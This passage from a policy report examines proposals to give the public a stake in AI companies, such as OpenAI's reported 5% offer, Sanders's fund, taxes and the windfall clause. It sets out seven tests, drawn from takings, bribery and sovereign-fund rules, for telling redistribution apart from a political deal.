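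A state corporation manages the Alaskan fund and a separate commission regulates oil wells, but the two are not very independent of each other. The governor appoints all six of the corporation's trustees, two of whom run state departments. One of those two has at times been the commissioner of natural resources, who leases state land to oil companies. The fund invests around the world, so a strict rule for Alaskan drillers would barely affect its existing investments, though the rule could reduce new royalties.

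Norway's parliament set up the country's oil fund in 1990. The money comes from heavy taxes on oil companies, the state's own shares in oil and gas fields, and dividends from Equinor, an oil company about two-thirds owned by the state. The fund is now worth more than $2 trillion, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*. That is about $360,000 for each Norwegian, but the fund doesn't make payments to individuals. The government spends roughly the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3% a year, through the national budget, under a guideline that parliament has followed since 2001.

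Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund for the finance ministry and invests all of it abroad. Other bodies license oil fields and check rig safety, and since 2004 the safety regulator has been separate from the agency that manages the oil. Norway still has a conflict between its roles as owner and regulator, because it owns most of Equinor. The fund adds little to that conflict, because Norwegian regulators have little effect on the value of shares in thousands of foreign companies.

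Both funds diversified by investing income from one industry across the world economy. Sanders's fund would instead hold half of the AI industry and little else. The bill doesn't clearly forbid the commission from selling shares, but each sale would give up some of the votes Sanders wants the public to have.

### Taxes on profits and tokens

Governments can also tax AI companies' profits instead of taking shares in the companies. An excess-profits tax is an extra tax on profits above a normal return. Suppose an AI company has invested $100 billion and makes $40 billion a year. If the law counts 10% as a normal return, the company has $30 billion of excess profit, and a 20% tax on that would raise $6 billion, or about $18 for each American. Kim Yong-beom, policy chief to South Korea's president, suggested a "citizen dividend" from AI's excess profits, according to 鲍's article *美国版“AI全民红利”？*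 on a Chinese financial news site.

A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge business customers for each million tokens that a model reads or writes. In a 2025 interview, Dario Amodei suggested that the government might use such a tax to take about 3% of AI companies' revenue. If companies sold $200 billion of AI services a year in the United States, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion.

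Whether the tax is on profits or tokens, a legislature would set it and decide how to spend the money. A profit tax would collect nothing from OpenAI while it is losing money, and large companies are good at moving profits to countries with lower taxes. A token tax would bring in money immediately, but it would add to the losses of unprofitable companies, and customers such as hospitals would pay part of it through higher prices. A fixed charge per token would also take a larger share of the price as prices fell, so a percentage of sales seems better.

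Gioino reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren published her own proposal for an AI tax shortly before Sanders made his case in the New York Times. Such taxes give the government no shareholder votes, which an opponent of politicised boards would consider their main advantage. Their revenue would depend on the AI sector's profits or sales, whereas revenue from the ordinary tax on company profits depends on profits across the whole economy.

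### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a different arrangement in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. They offered an illustrative schedule, which works like income tax brackets:

| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in that bracket that the company gives away |
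|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company with $200 billion in profit would owe 1% of the $80 billion above the first threshold, or $800 million, which is about ten cents for each person on Earth. A company with $2.4 trillion in profit, far more than any company has ever made, would owe about $251 billion, or roughly $30 a person. The money was meant to benefit humanity in general, so Americans would have no special claim to it.

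A company might sign a windfall clause because the promise costs little today. Its owners probably think the profits that would trigger the clause are unlikely, and signing would earn goodwill from employees, the public and governments. Because it can earn goodwill from governments, the clause can also be a political gesture. Once signed, though, it would bind the company regardless of how officials treated the company.

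The promise would be hardest to enforce when it mattered most, because the company would then have a noticeable part of the world's income and could afford a strong legal defense. The company could also move its profitable business into a new company that had never signed. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said that anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received a large shareholding instead.

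### AI shares in Trump Accounts

In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting AI companies' shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Semafor also reported that Altman had imagined a hybrid of the accounts and Alaska's fund.

In November, Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which now owns xAI, pledged one new share to every active Trump Account, and Musk promised to match it from his own holdings. The two shares were worth about $255 a child, or nearly $18 billion if all of the roughly 70 million accounts qualify, according to Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*. SpaceX hasn't said whether accounts that no parent has claimed will count.

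SpaceX's half of the gift will dilute existing shareholders by about 0.5%. Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, so he bears nearly half of that dilution. Families generally can't sell donated shares for five years or until the account's growth period ends, whichever comes first. *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that SpaceX's share price had already fallen about 13% in the five weeks after Musk's first promise, during a wider fall in AI-linked shares.

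Individual accounts for children prevent officials from controlling the shares, but they leave out adults, including the workers most likely to lose their jobs to AI. If OpenAI's proposed 5% were split evenly among 70 million accounts, each child would get about $610.

Musk's gift isn't public redistribution, since no rule required it and he could decide not to repeat it. The same is true of Anthropic's pledges. In October the company promised at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund (Rao 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*), but it did not say whether the shares would go directly to Americans (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin 2026, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*). Its founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, worth $112 billion, but Canelakes points out that the fine print lets them change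 their minds (2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). A legislature could turn any of these gifts into redistribution by requiring the same of every large AI company.

### What each person would receive

At OpenAI's March valuation, 5% of the company is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. A fund that held this stake and paid out 5% of its value every year would give each person about $6 a year. Anthropic's valuation reached $1.5 trillion in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $220 per person and pay $11 a year, if all of it went to Americans.

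| Form | Who pays | Who decides the payout | Yearly amount per person | Rises with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI in a public fund | OpenAI's shareholders | Not settled | $6 | One company's value |
| Sanders's fund | Shareholders of all large AI companies | Congress | $1,030 | The AI sector's value |
| Profit or token tax, as in the examples | AI companies and their customers | Congress | $18 | One company's profits, or the sector's sales |
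| Windfall clause, at $2.4 trillion in profit | The company's shareholders | Whoever the clause names | $30, worldwide | One company's profits |
| SpaceX shares in Trump Accounts | SpaceX's shareholders and Musk | SpaceX and Musk | $255 per child, in shares | One company's value |
| Alaska's fund | Oil companies, through royalties | State legislature | $1,000 in 2025 | The world economy |
| Norway's fund | Oil companies and state oil holdings | Parliament | About $10,700, spent through the budget | The world economy |

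Sanders's fund would pay out by far the most of the American proposals because it would own half the industry. Valuing that half at $7 trillion implies that the whole industry is worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic are worth about $2.4 trillion together at the valuations above, so most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers, data centres and the AI businesses of companies like Google. The estimate also assumes that investors would still value these companies as highly after losing half the votes and facing the tax on new shares, which seems unlikely.

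The fund would also need cash. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. To cover that with dividends, AI companies would have to pay $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive the other half. All the companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. If dividends fell short, the fund would have to sell shares. OpenAI pays no dividends, so a fund holding 5% of it would also have to sell shares to make payouts. A fund that sold a twentieth of its remaining shares each year would have sold about 40% of its original holding after a decade.

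Payments from any fund of AI shares would fall in proportion to share prices. A 13% drop like SpaceX's would reduce the Sanders payment from $1,030 to about $895, and a crash that halved AI share prices would reduce it to about $515. Asked about companies that make no profit, Sanders said the public couldn't lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting it." This is true of the original shares, but a family that relied on the payment would still lose income.

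The payout rule determines how quickly that would happen. Sanders's bill averages the fund's value over a single year, so the payment would reach $515 once prices had stayed low for a full year. Alaska's formula skips the most recent year and averages the five before it, so the payment would hold steady at first, then fall by about $100 a year for five years. Tax revenue doesn't depend directly on share prices, though a crash that came with falling sales and profits would reduce it too.

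## Tests that separate redistribution from a political deal

A cheque for $125 buys a family the same groceries whether Congress required the payment or OpenAI offered it to please an official. The difference lies in how the company and the government arrange the transfer, and outsiders can check much of that without knowing anyone's motives. They can ask seven questions:

- Does a statute set the transfer, or do officials negotiate it?
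- Does it bind every company of the same kind?
- Is it separate, in timing and in the people involved, from decisions the government is making about the payer?
- Do citizens have a legal right to the proceeds?
- Is the holder of the money or shares independent of the regulator?
- Has the government published the terms and its contacts with the company?
- Would the company still owe the transfer if the government turned against it?

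This report compiled the seven questions, and the list has no legal authority and isn't used by any court or official body. The questions about statutes, equal treatment and publication come from legal scholarship on government deals. The question about pending decisions adapts American law on building permits and gifts, and the one about the holder comes from international codes for state-owned funds and companies. The questions about citizens' rights and a hostile government follow from the definition of public redistribution and have no outside source.

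### What a government may demand for a permit

American courts have spent decades on a similar problem in disputes over building permits. An authority that can refuse a permit may be tempted to ask for something unrelated in return for it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) gives the example of a planning commission that won't let a woman build on her vacant lot unless she hosts its annual holiday party in her backyard. She will probably agree if the permit is worth more to her than the trouble of the party. The commission then gets to use her land without paying, although the Constitution's Takings Clause requires governments to pay for property they take.

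The Court uses two tests to identify such demands. The first, "essential nexus", requires the condition to serve the same purpose that would justify refusing the permit. In *Nollan* (1987), California's coastal commission would let a couple replace their beach bungalow with a larger house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The commission was worried that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. A path for people already on the beach would not improve that view, so the demand failed the test.

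The second test is "rough proportionality" between the demand and the harm the project would do. In *Dolan* (1994), the owner of a plumbing supply shop in Oregon wanted to expand it, and the city asked for some of her land for flood control and a cycle path. Both uses were connected to the project, which would increase flooding and traffic. But the city had not shown that the expansion would do enough harm to justify taking that much land. The city had to look at her particular case, though it didn't need an exact calculation.

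In *Koontz* (2013), the Court applied both tests to demands for money. A Florida agency had told a landowner to shrink his project or pay for work on public land miles away, and denied the permit when he refused. In *Sheetz*, the justices held unanimously that a demand is not exempt from the tests just because a legislature made it. George Sheetz had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to put a small prefabricated house on his land, under a fixed schedule set by the county's elected legislators. The justices left open whether a fee schedule must fit each property as closely as a one-off demand must.

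Suppose officials hold back an AI model because it could help people attack computer systems. A demand for a better safety classifier has an obvious nexus with that danger. So does a fee for testing the model, and a $20 million fee is proportionate if the testing costs $20 million. A demand for 5% of OpenAI would fail both the nexus and proportionality tests. The shares wouldn't make the model safer, and at $42.6 billion they would be worth more than 2,000 times the cost of testing it.

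A defender of the stake could argue that the shares would compensate people who may lose their jobs to AI. That would connect the stake to a real danger, but not the one officials were reviewing in 2026. If Congress told officials to weigh job losses too, they would have a better case for asking for money, but they would still need to show that 5% roughly matched the damage.

These cases do not make OpenAI's offer illegal, because they concern land and protect owners from government demands, and a company that volunteers its shares has no reason to sue. Justice Sotomayor added in *Sheetz* that the tests apply only if the government would owe compensation for taking the same thing outright. Shares might well qualify. In 2015 the Court held that the government had to pay raisin farmers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. The government had argued that this was a condition of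 being allowed to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling raisins is not a special privilege, and contrasted it with selling dangerous pesticides, on which an earlier case had let the government impose conditions. An AI model that can break into computers resembles the pesticide more than the raisins. But the condition in the pesticide case was that the maker let the government use and disclose its safety data, which is very different from handing over a share of the company.

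### Gifts and bribes

Under American federal law, a company commits bribery if it corruptly gives, offers or promises something of value to influence an official act, even if the official refuses. A lesser offence covers rewards for an official act without any exchange. In 1999 the Supreme Court read even the lesser offence narrowly, in a case about an agricultural trade group that had given the agriculture secretary tennis tickets, luggage and other presents worth about $5,900. The Court held that prosecutors had to link the presents to a particular official act, and that showing the group had business with his department and wanted his goodwill was not enough.

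Releasing a model would surely count as an official act. But nobody has reported that officials promised OpenAI a release in return for shares, and the shares would go to the government, not the officials. The bribery law covers benefits that go to someone else, so a company can bribe an official by donating to the official's favourite charity. But it probably doesn't cover payments to the public treasury, since companies routinely and lawfully pay the government to settle cases. On the reported facts, OpenAI's offer was not a bribe.

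The ethics rules for federal employees are stricter and make a better model for a test. Most executive branch employees may not accept a gift worth more than $20 from a company that wants something from their agency, or gifts totalling more than $50 from that company in a year, and nobody has to prove that a gift bought a favour. A Commerce Department official testing an OpenAI model therefore can't let the company pay for a $60 dinner, but could discuss a gift of $42.6 billion in shares because the government would own them.

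This makes sense if the only danger is officials enriching themselves, but politicians also benefit from announcing a windfall, as Trump has done with the Intel shares. The test about pending decisions applies the reasoning behind the ethics rules to gifts to a government. Officials should not negotiate a transfer while deciding something important about the payer, and different people should handle the negotiation and the decision.

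Timing alone will do little to separate redistribution from a political deal, because a frontier AI company nearly always has another model on the way. Separate personnel would help more, although both groups may answer to the same president. The most reliable separation is a law that fixes the amount and the date, leaving nothing to negotiate.

### Deals in place of rules

In 2008 the US government had no general power to rescue failing investment banks and insurers, so it used contracts. It arranged the sale of the bank Bear Stearns to JPMorgan, and took nearly 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a loan. Davidoff (2008), in *Puzzled by the government's response to the financial crisis?*, described a team led by investment bankers that pushed its legal authority to the limit through one-off deals. Davidoff and David Zaring, both law professors, called this "regulation by deal" in a 2009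 article with that title. They thought officials still took care to find a statute that could support each deal. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, thought the law hardly constrained the officials.

By early 2017 the government had paid out $623 billion for the rescues and got back about $698 billion, according to *Transactional Administration* by Solomon (formerly Davidoff) and Zaring (2018). They accept such deals in a financial crisis, when a week's delay could bring down more banks, but worry about deals as an ordinary way of making policy. Their first example is the air-conditioning company Carrier, which in 2016 promised Trump that it would keep jobs in the United States in return for state tax breaks.

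Such a deal avoids the public notice and comment that a federal rule normally requires. A competitor that loses out can seldom challenge it in court, and the company that signed it may be afraid to. Solomon and Zaring therefore propose that the government publish its deals, take its time over them, have explicit legal authority for them, and treat similar companies alike. They base the requirement for legal authority on a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because no statute allowed it.

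They call these "soft principles" that courts may not enforce, though Congress could enact most of them. Some people will object that even this goes too far, because federal rule-making is slow and a government that can only act through rules may act too late. That is a strong argument for letting officials hold back a dangerous model on short notice, but a poor one for private talks about sharing wealth. OpenAI and the administration had been discussing a stake for more than a year, and nobody would have been hurt if Congress had spent that year on a bill.

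Equal treatment matters because a deal with one company can harm its competitors. Iqbal (2026), in *When the State Joins the Cap Table*, describes how the Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred shares in the rare-earth producer MP Materials, lent it $150 million and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. A competing mine without that guarantee would have to survive any fall in prices on its own. Patterson and Mallaby count about 30 such deals that the administration had announced by July 2026.

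Disclosure should cover the contacts between officials and the company as well as the terms of the deal. Intel published the main terms of its deal at once, but the public learned of a Commerce Department lawyer's warning to the company only because a shareholder sued. Records of many conversations about a stake in OpenAI would also be hard to obtain, since most of the White House is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Solomon and Zaring suggest running presidential deals through an office the Act covers, such as the Office of Management and Budget.

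### Who holds the shares and who benefits

The Santiago Principles, 24 principles that a group of state funds drew up in 2008, are the closest thing to international rules for a public wealth fund. The funds' own association, IFSWF, includes them in *Implementing the Santiago Principles* (2016). Under the principles, the government sets a fund's objectives and the managers carry them out independently. The fund should publish audited accounts each year and should not exploit privileged information or improper government influence when it competes with private investors. Turkey's sovereign fund, TVF, gives a fuller version in *Efforts to Regulate Sovereign Wealth Funds (SWF)*, which adds that a fund should disclose where its money comes from, its legal ties to other parts of the state and any aims that are not financial. An American fund that followed the principles would have to reveal how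 it got its OpenAI shares and what connection it had with the Commerce Department.

According to IFSWF's *Santiago Principles*, the principles are voluntary and subject to local law, and members assess themselves. Global SWF's *Call for Action* (2023) argued that the principles needed to be completely rewritten. Das, in *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, defends them as a full system of financial governance that critics mistake for transparency guidelines. Das advises IFSWF, so this is partly a defence of IFSWF's own work. A fund can follow the principles even if no legislature created it. Azerbaijan's president set up the country's oil fund by decree in 1999, and the fund helped to found IFSWF.

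Under the principles, a fund should also seek the best return for the risk it takes and vote its shares to protect their value. This would help stop a president from using the fund's votes to punish a company. But managers of a fund that owned only AI shares would want lenient AI regulation if they followed this advice, so the regulator must also be independent of the fund and of whoever spends its money. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015) recommends this separation and acknowledges that enforcing the law against a state's own companies can cause friction inside government.

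None of these codes gives citizens a right to be paid. The Santiago Principles require only that a fund disclose its general approach to withdrawals. A legal right matters because officials who decide each year who gets the money can time a payment for an election, or cut it, as Alaska's governor did in 2016. It is also harder to argue that the public has received anything if the shares become another government asset.

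### If the government turned hostile

The last test can be applied to a hypothetical new president who campaigned against OpenAI and blocks its next model. A tax would still have to be paid, but if the company could cancel the transfer, it was probably buying something with the payments. The test therefore depends on clauses such as a right to take the shares back or to stop instalments. A company that promised 1% of its shares a year for five years, with a right to withdraw, would give officials a reason to keep it happy throughout.

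Trump said in June that the public could "essentially become a partner" in AI companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Partners usually look after each other's business. Redistribution should instead resemble taxation, where the collector owes the taxpayer only fair treatment.

A company that hands over its shares all at once passes this test automatically, even if it was paying in advance for a favour. A completed transfer therefore also has to pass the test about pending decisions.

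### The tests applied to six cases

The answers below describe each case as reporters and official documents had described it by early December 2026.

| | OpenAI's 5% offer | Sanders bill | Alaska fund | Intel stake | Chip revenue share | Camden and Amboy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by statute? | Unknown; Congress may have to act | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Binds the whole class? | No; rivals invited | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
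| Separate from pending decisions? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paid to citizens by right? | Unknown | No; Congress decides each year | Partly | No | No | No |
| Holder independent of regulator? | Unknown | Partly | Partly | No | Unknown | No |
| Terms and contacts published? | No | Terms yes, contacts unknown | Terms yes, contacts unknown | Terms yes, contacts only through a lawsuit | Partly, through Trump's remarks | Terms yes, contacts no |
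| Owed to a hostile government? | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes; shares already issued | No | No |

The tests measure different things, so their answers should not be added up. The chip revenue share and the Camden and Amboy bargain are clearly political deals, because the payment depended on what the government did for the payer. Nvidia would owe nothing without a licence to sell, and New Jersey would have lost its railway shares if it had let in a competitor. Alaska's fund comes closest to plain redistribution. Its weak points are that politicians can cut the dividend and the governor appoints the trustees.

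The hostility test is the only one Intel clearly passes, because the company can't take its shares back if the government turns on it. But the test doesn't account for the fact that an official had already offered the administration's goodwill while pressing for the deal.

OpenAI's offer fails three tests and leaves four open. The failures are serious, particularly because one of the officials Altman reportedly approached, Howard Lutnick, runs the department that tests models. The company and the government could settle the four open tests by publishing a draft. As reported, the offer is a proposal that could become a political deal, but nobody has shown that an exchange took place.

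### Bought laws, sincere gifts and compulsory stakes

A statute offers little protection if the payer bought its passage. New Jersey's legislature approved the railway's monopoly in a public vote, and only the other tests show what was wrong with it. A deal made through a general law would be harder to detect. Suppose Congress required every large AI company to give up 5% of its shares and, in the same bill, banned state AI laws. If the companies expected state laws to cost them 8% of their value, they would gladly accept the trade, and the transfer might still pass every test.

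A clause that cancelled the transfer if a court restored the state laws would suggest that the companies were paying for the ban. Without such a clause, an investigator would have to rely on lobbying records and drafts. Congress could make the bargain more visible by voting on the transfer and the ban separately, though legislators could still trade votes.

A sincere gift can also be mistaken for a political deal. Altman talked with Bernie Sanders about public equity, in what Fortune (2026) called a private overture. Sanders had no say over the release of OpenAI's models, so the talk is some evidence that Altman wasn't only courting the administration. It isn't strong evidence, because Sanders had just proposed taking half the company, and Altman had an obvious interest in persuading him to seek less.

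The tests can't show what Altman wants, and they don't need to. A judge who would never favour a friend still has to step aside from the friend's case, because nobody else can be sure of that. The same applies to officials who would never let $42.6 billion in shares affect their view of a model. Strict rules will put off some honest donors, and the public will lose their gifts. But a donor who mainly wants to share wealth can usually agree to an arrangement with less conflict of interest.

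The Sanders bill shows that a transfer can be real redistribution and still weaken regulation. It passes most of the tests, but it would give the government a far larger conflict of interest as both owner and regulator than OpenAI's offer would. If the fund held $7 trillion of AI shares, a safety rule that cut their price by 10% would cost it $700 billion, more than 160 times what a 5% stake in OpenAI would lose from the same drop. The bill's independent commission would keep the shares away from the officials who test models, but Congress would still write safety laws while spending the fund's income.

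*Sam Altman's $42 Billion Offer to Make Washington Stop Asking Questions* (The State of AI, 2026), an opinion article on a marketing site, argues that nobody who checks a company should have a financial interest in the result. It adds that public ownership would hurt even an honest company, because outsiders could no longer tell whether its models had passed on their merits. The article goes too far in concluding that nobody would be left to check, since foreign regulators and private evaluators would own no shares. But the US government's approval would be worth less to a company that had earned it.

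### A 5% offer that would pass

OpenAI could keep the 5% figure but publicly ask Congress to apply it as a one-off tax on the value of every AI developer above a published size. The tax could use the thresholds in California's SB 53. Companies could pay in cash or in non-voting shares. This choice matters legally because a government can tax without paying compensation, but the raisin case suggests that it might have to pay for particular property it takes.

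Congress taxed companies on the value of their capital stock for much of the period between 1916 and 1945, but at rates far below 1%, so a court might closely scrutinize a 5% rate. The bill would contain no provisions on model releases or state laws. The tax would be due on a fixed date, and no company would get a refund if the government later blocked one of its models.

Iqbal recommends settling who can sell a government's shares, and when, before the government acquires them. In this case, trustees with fixed terms would hold the shares outside the Commerce Department. Once a company's stock began trading, they would sell an equal number of its shares every month for three years and invest the money in companies around the world, much as Norway does with its oil income. If OpenAI's price stayed the same, they would sell about $1.2 billion a month. A safety rule that cut the price by 10%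 would cost the fund $4.3 billion at the start, half that after 18 months, and almost nothing after three years.

During those three years the government would still want a high sale price. The fixed schedule would stop officials from choosing a good moment to sell, but it couldn't stop them from delaying a rule until the sales were over. Staff who test models would therefore need fixed terms as well, and could not help run the fund. They and the fund's staff would publicly disclose their meetings with AI companies.

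The law would give every resident an equal payment under a set formula, without a yearly vote, and anyone who didn't receive it could sue. If only OpenAI and Anthropic paid, at the valuations used earlier, the fund would get about $118 billion, or $345 a person. A 5% annual payout would give each person $17 a year. A later Congress could repeal the payment, but it would have to do it openly.

OpenAI would lose whatever protection it hoped to gain. In the earlier example, giving away 5% was worthwhile for the owners only if it roughly halved a 50% chance of losing a fifth of the company. Under the redesigned offer, that chance could stay at 50%. The owners would then expect to keep 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of what they had, compared with 90% if they gave nothing. At OpenAI's March valuation, the difference is about $38 billion. The company would also lose the credit for a voluntary gift, and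 investors could no longer treat the shareholding as a sign that the government would support OpenAI.

If OpenAI rejected this version, that would be some evidence that it had wanted protection, but not proof. The company might reasonably fear that a Congress that had taken 5% would soon demand 50%.

The president would lose a shareholding to claim credit for and something to bargain with in dealings with companies. Congress would give up its yearly say over the money. The public would have no votes in the companies, and would miss out if AI shares rose faster than the rest of the market. The lack of votes is a serious loss for anyone who agrees with Sanders that people should be able to slow AI down, though Congress can also do that by passing a law on model releases.

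Passing the bill would be the hardest part and could take years. In the meantime, OpenAI could put 5% of its shares into an irrevocable trust for the public, with trustees not appointed by any official. The trust would fail the tests for a statute and equal treatment. It might still earn the company some goodwill in Washington, but the officials deciding on its next model would have no shares to protect.
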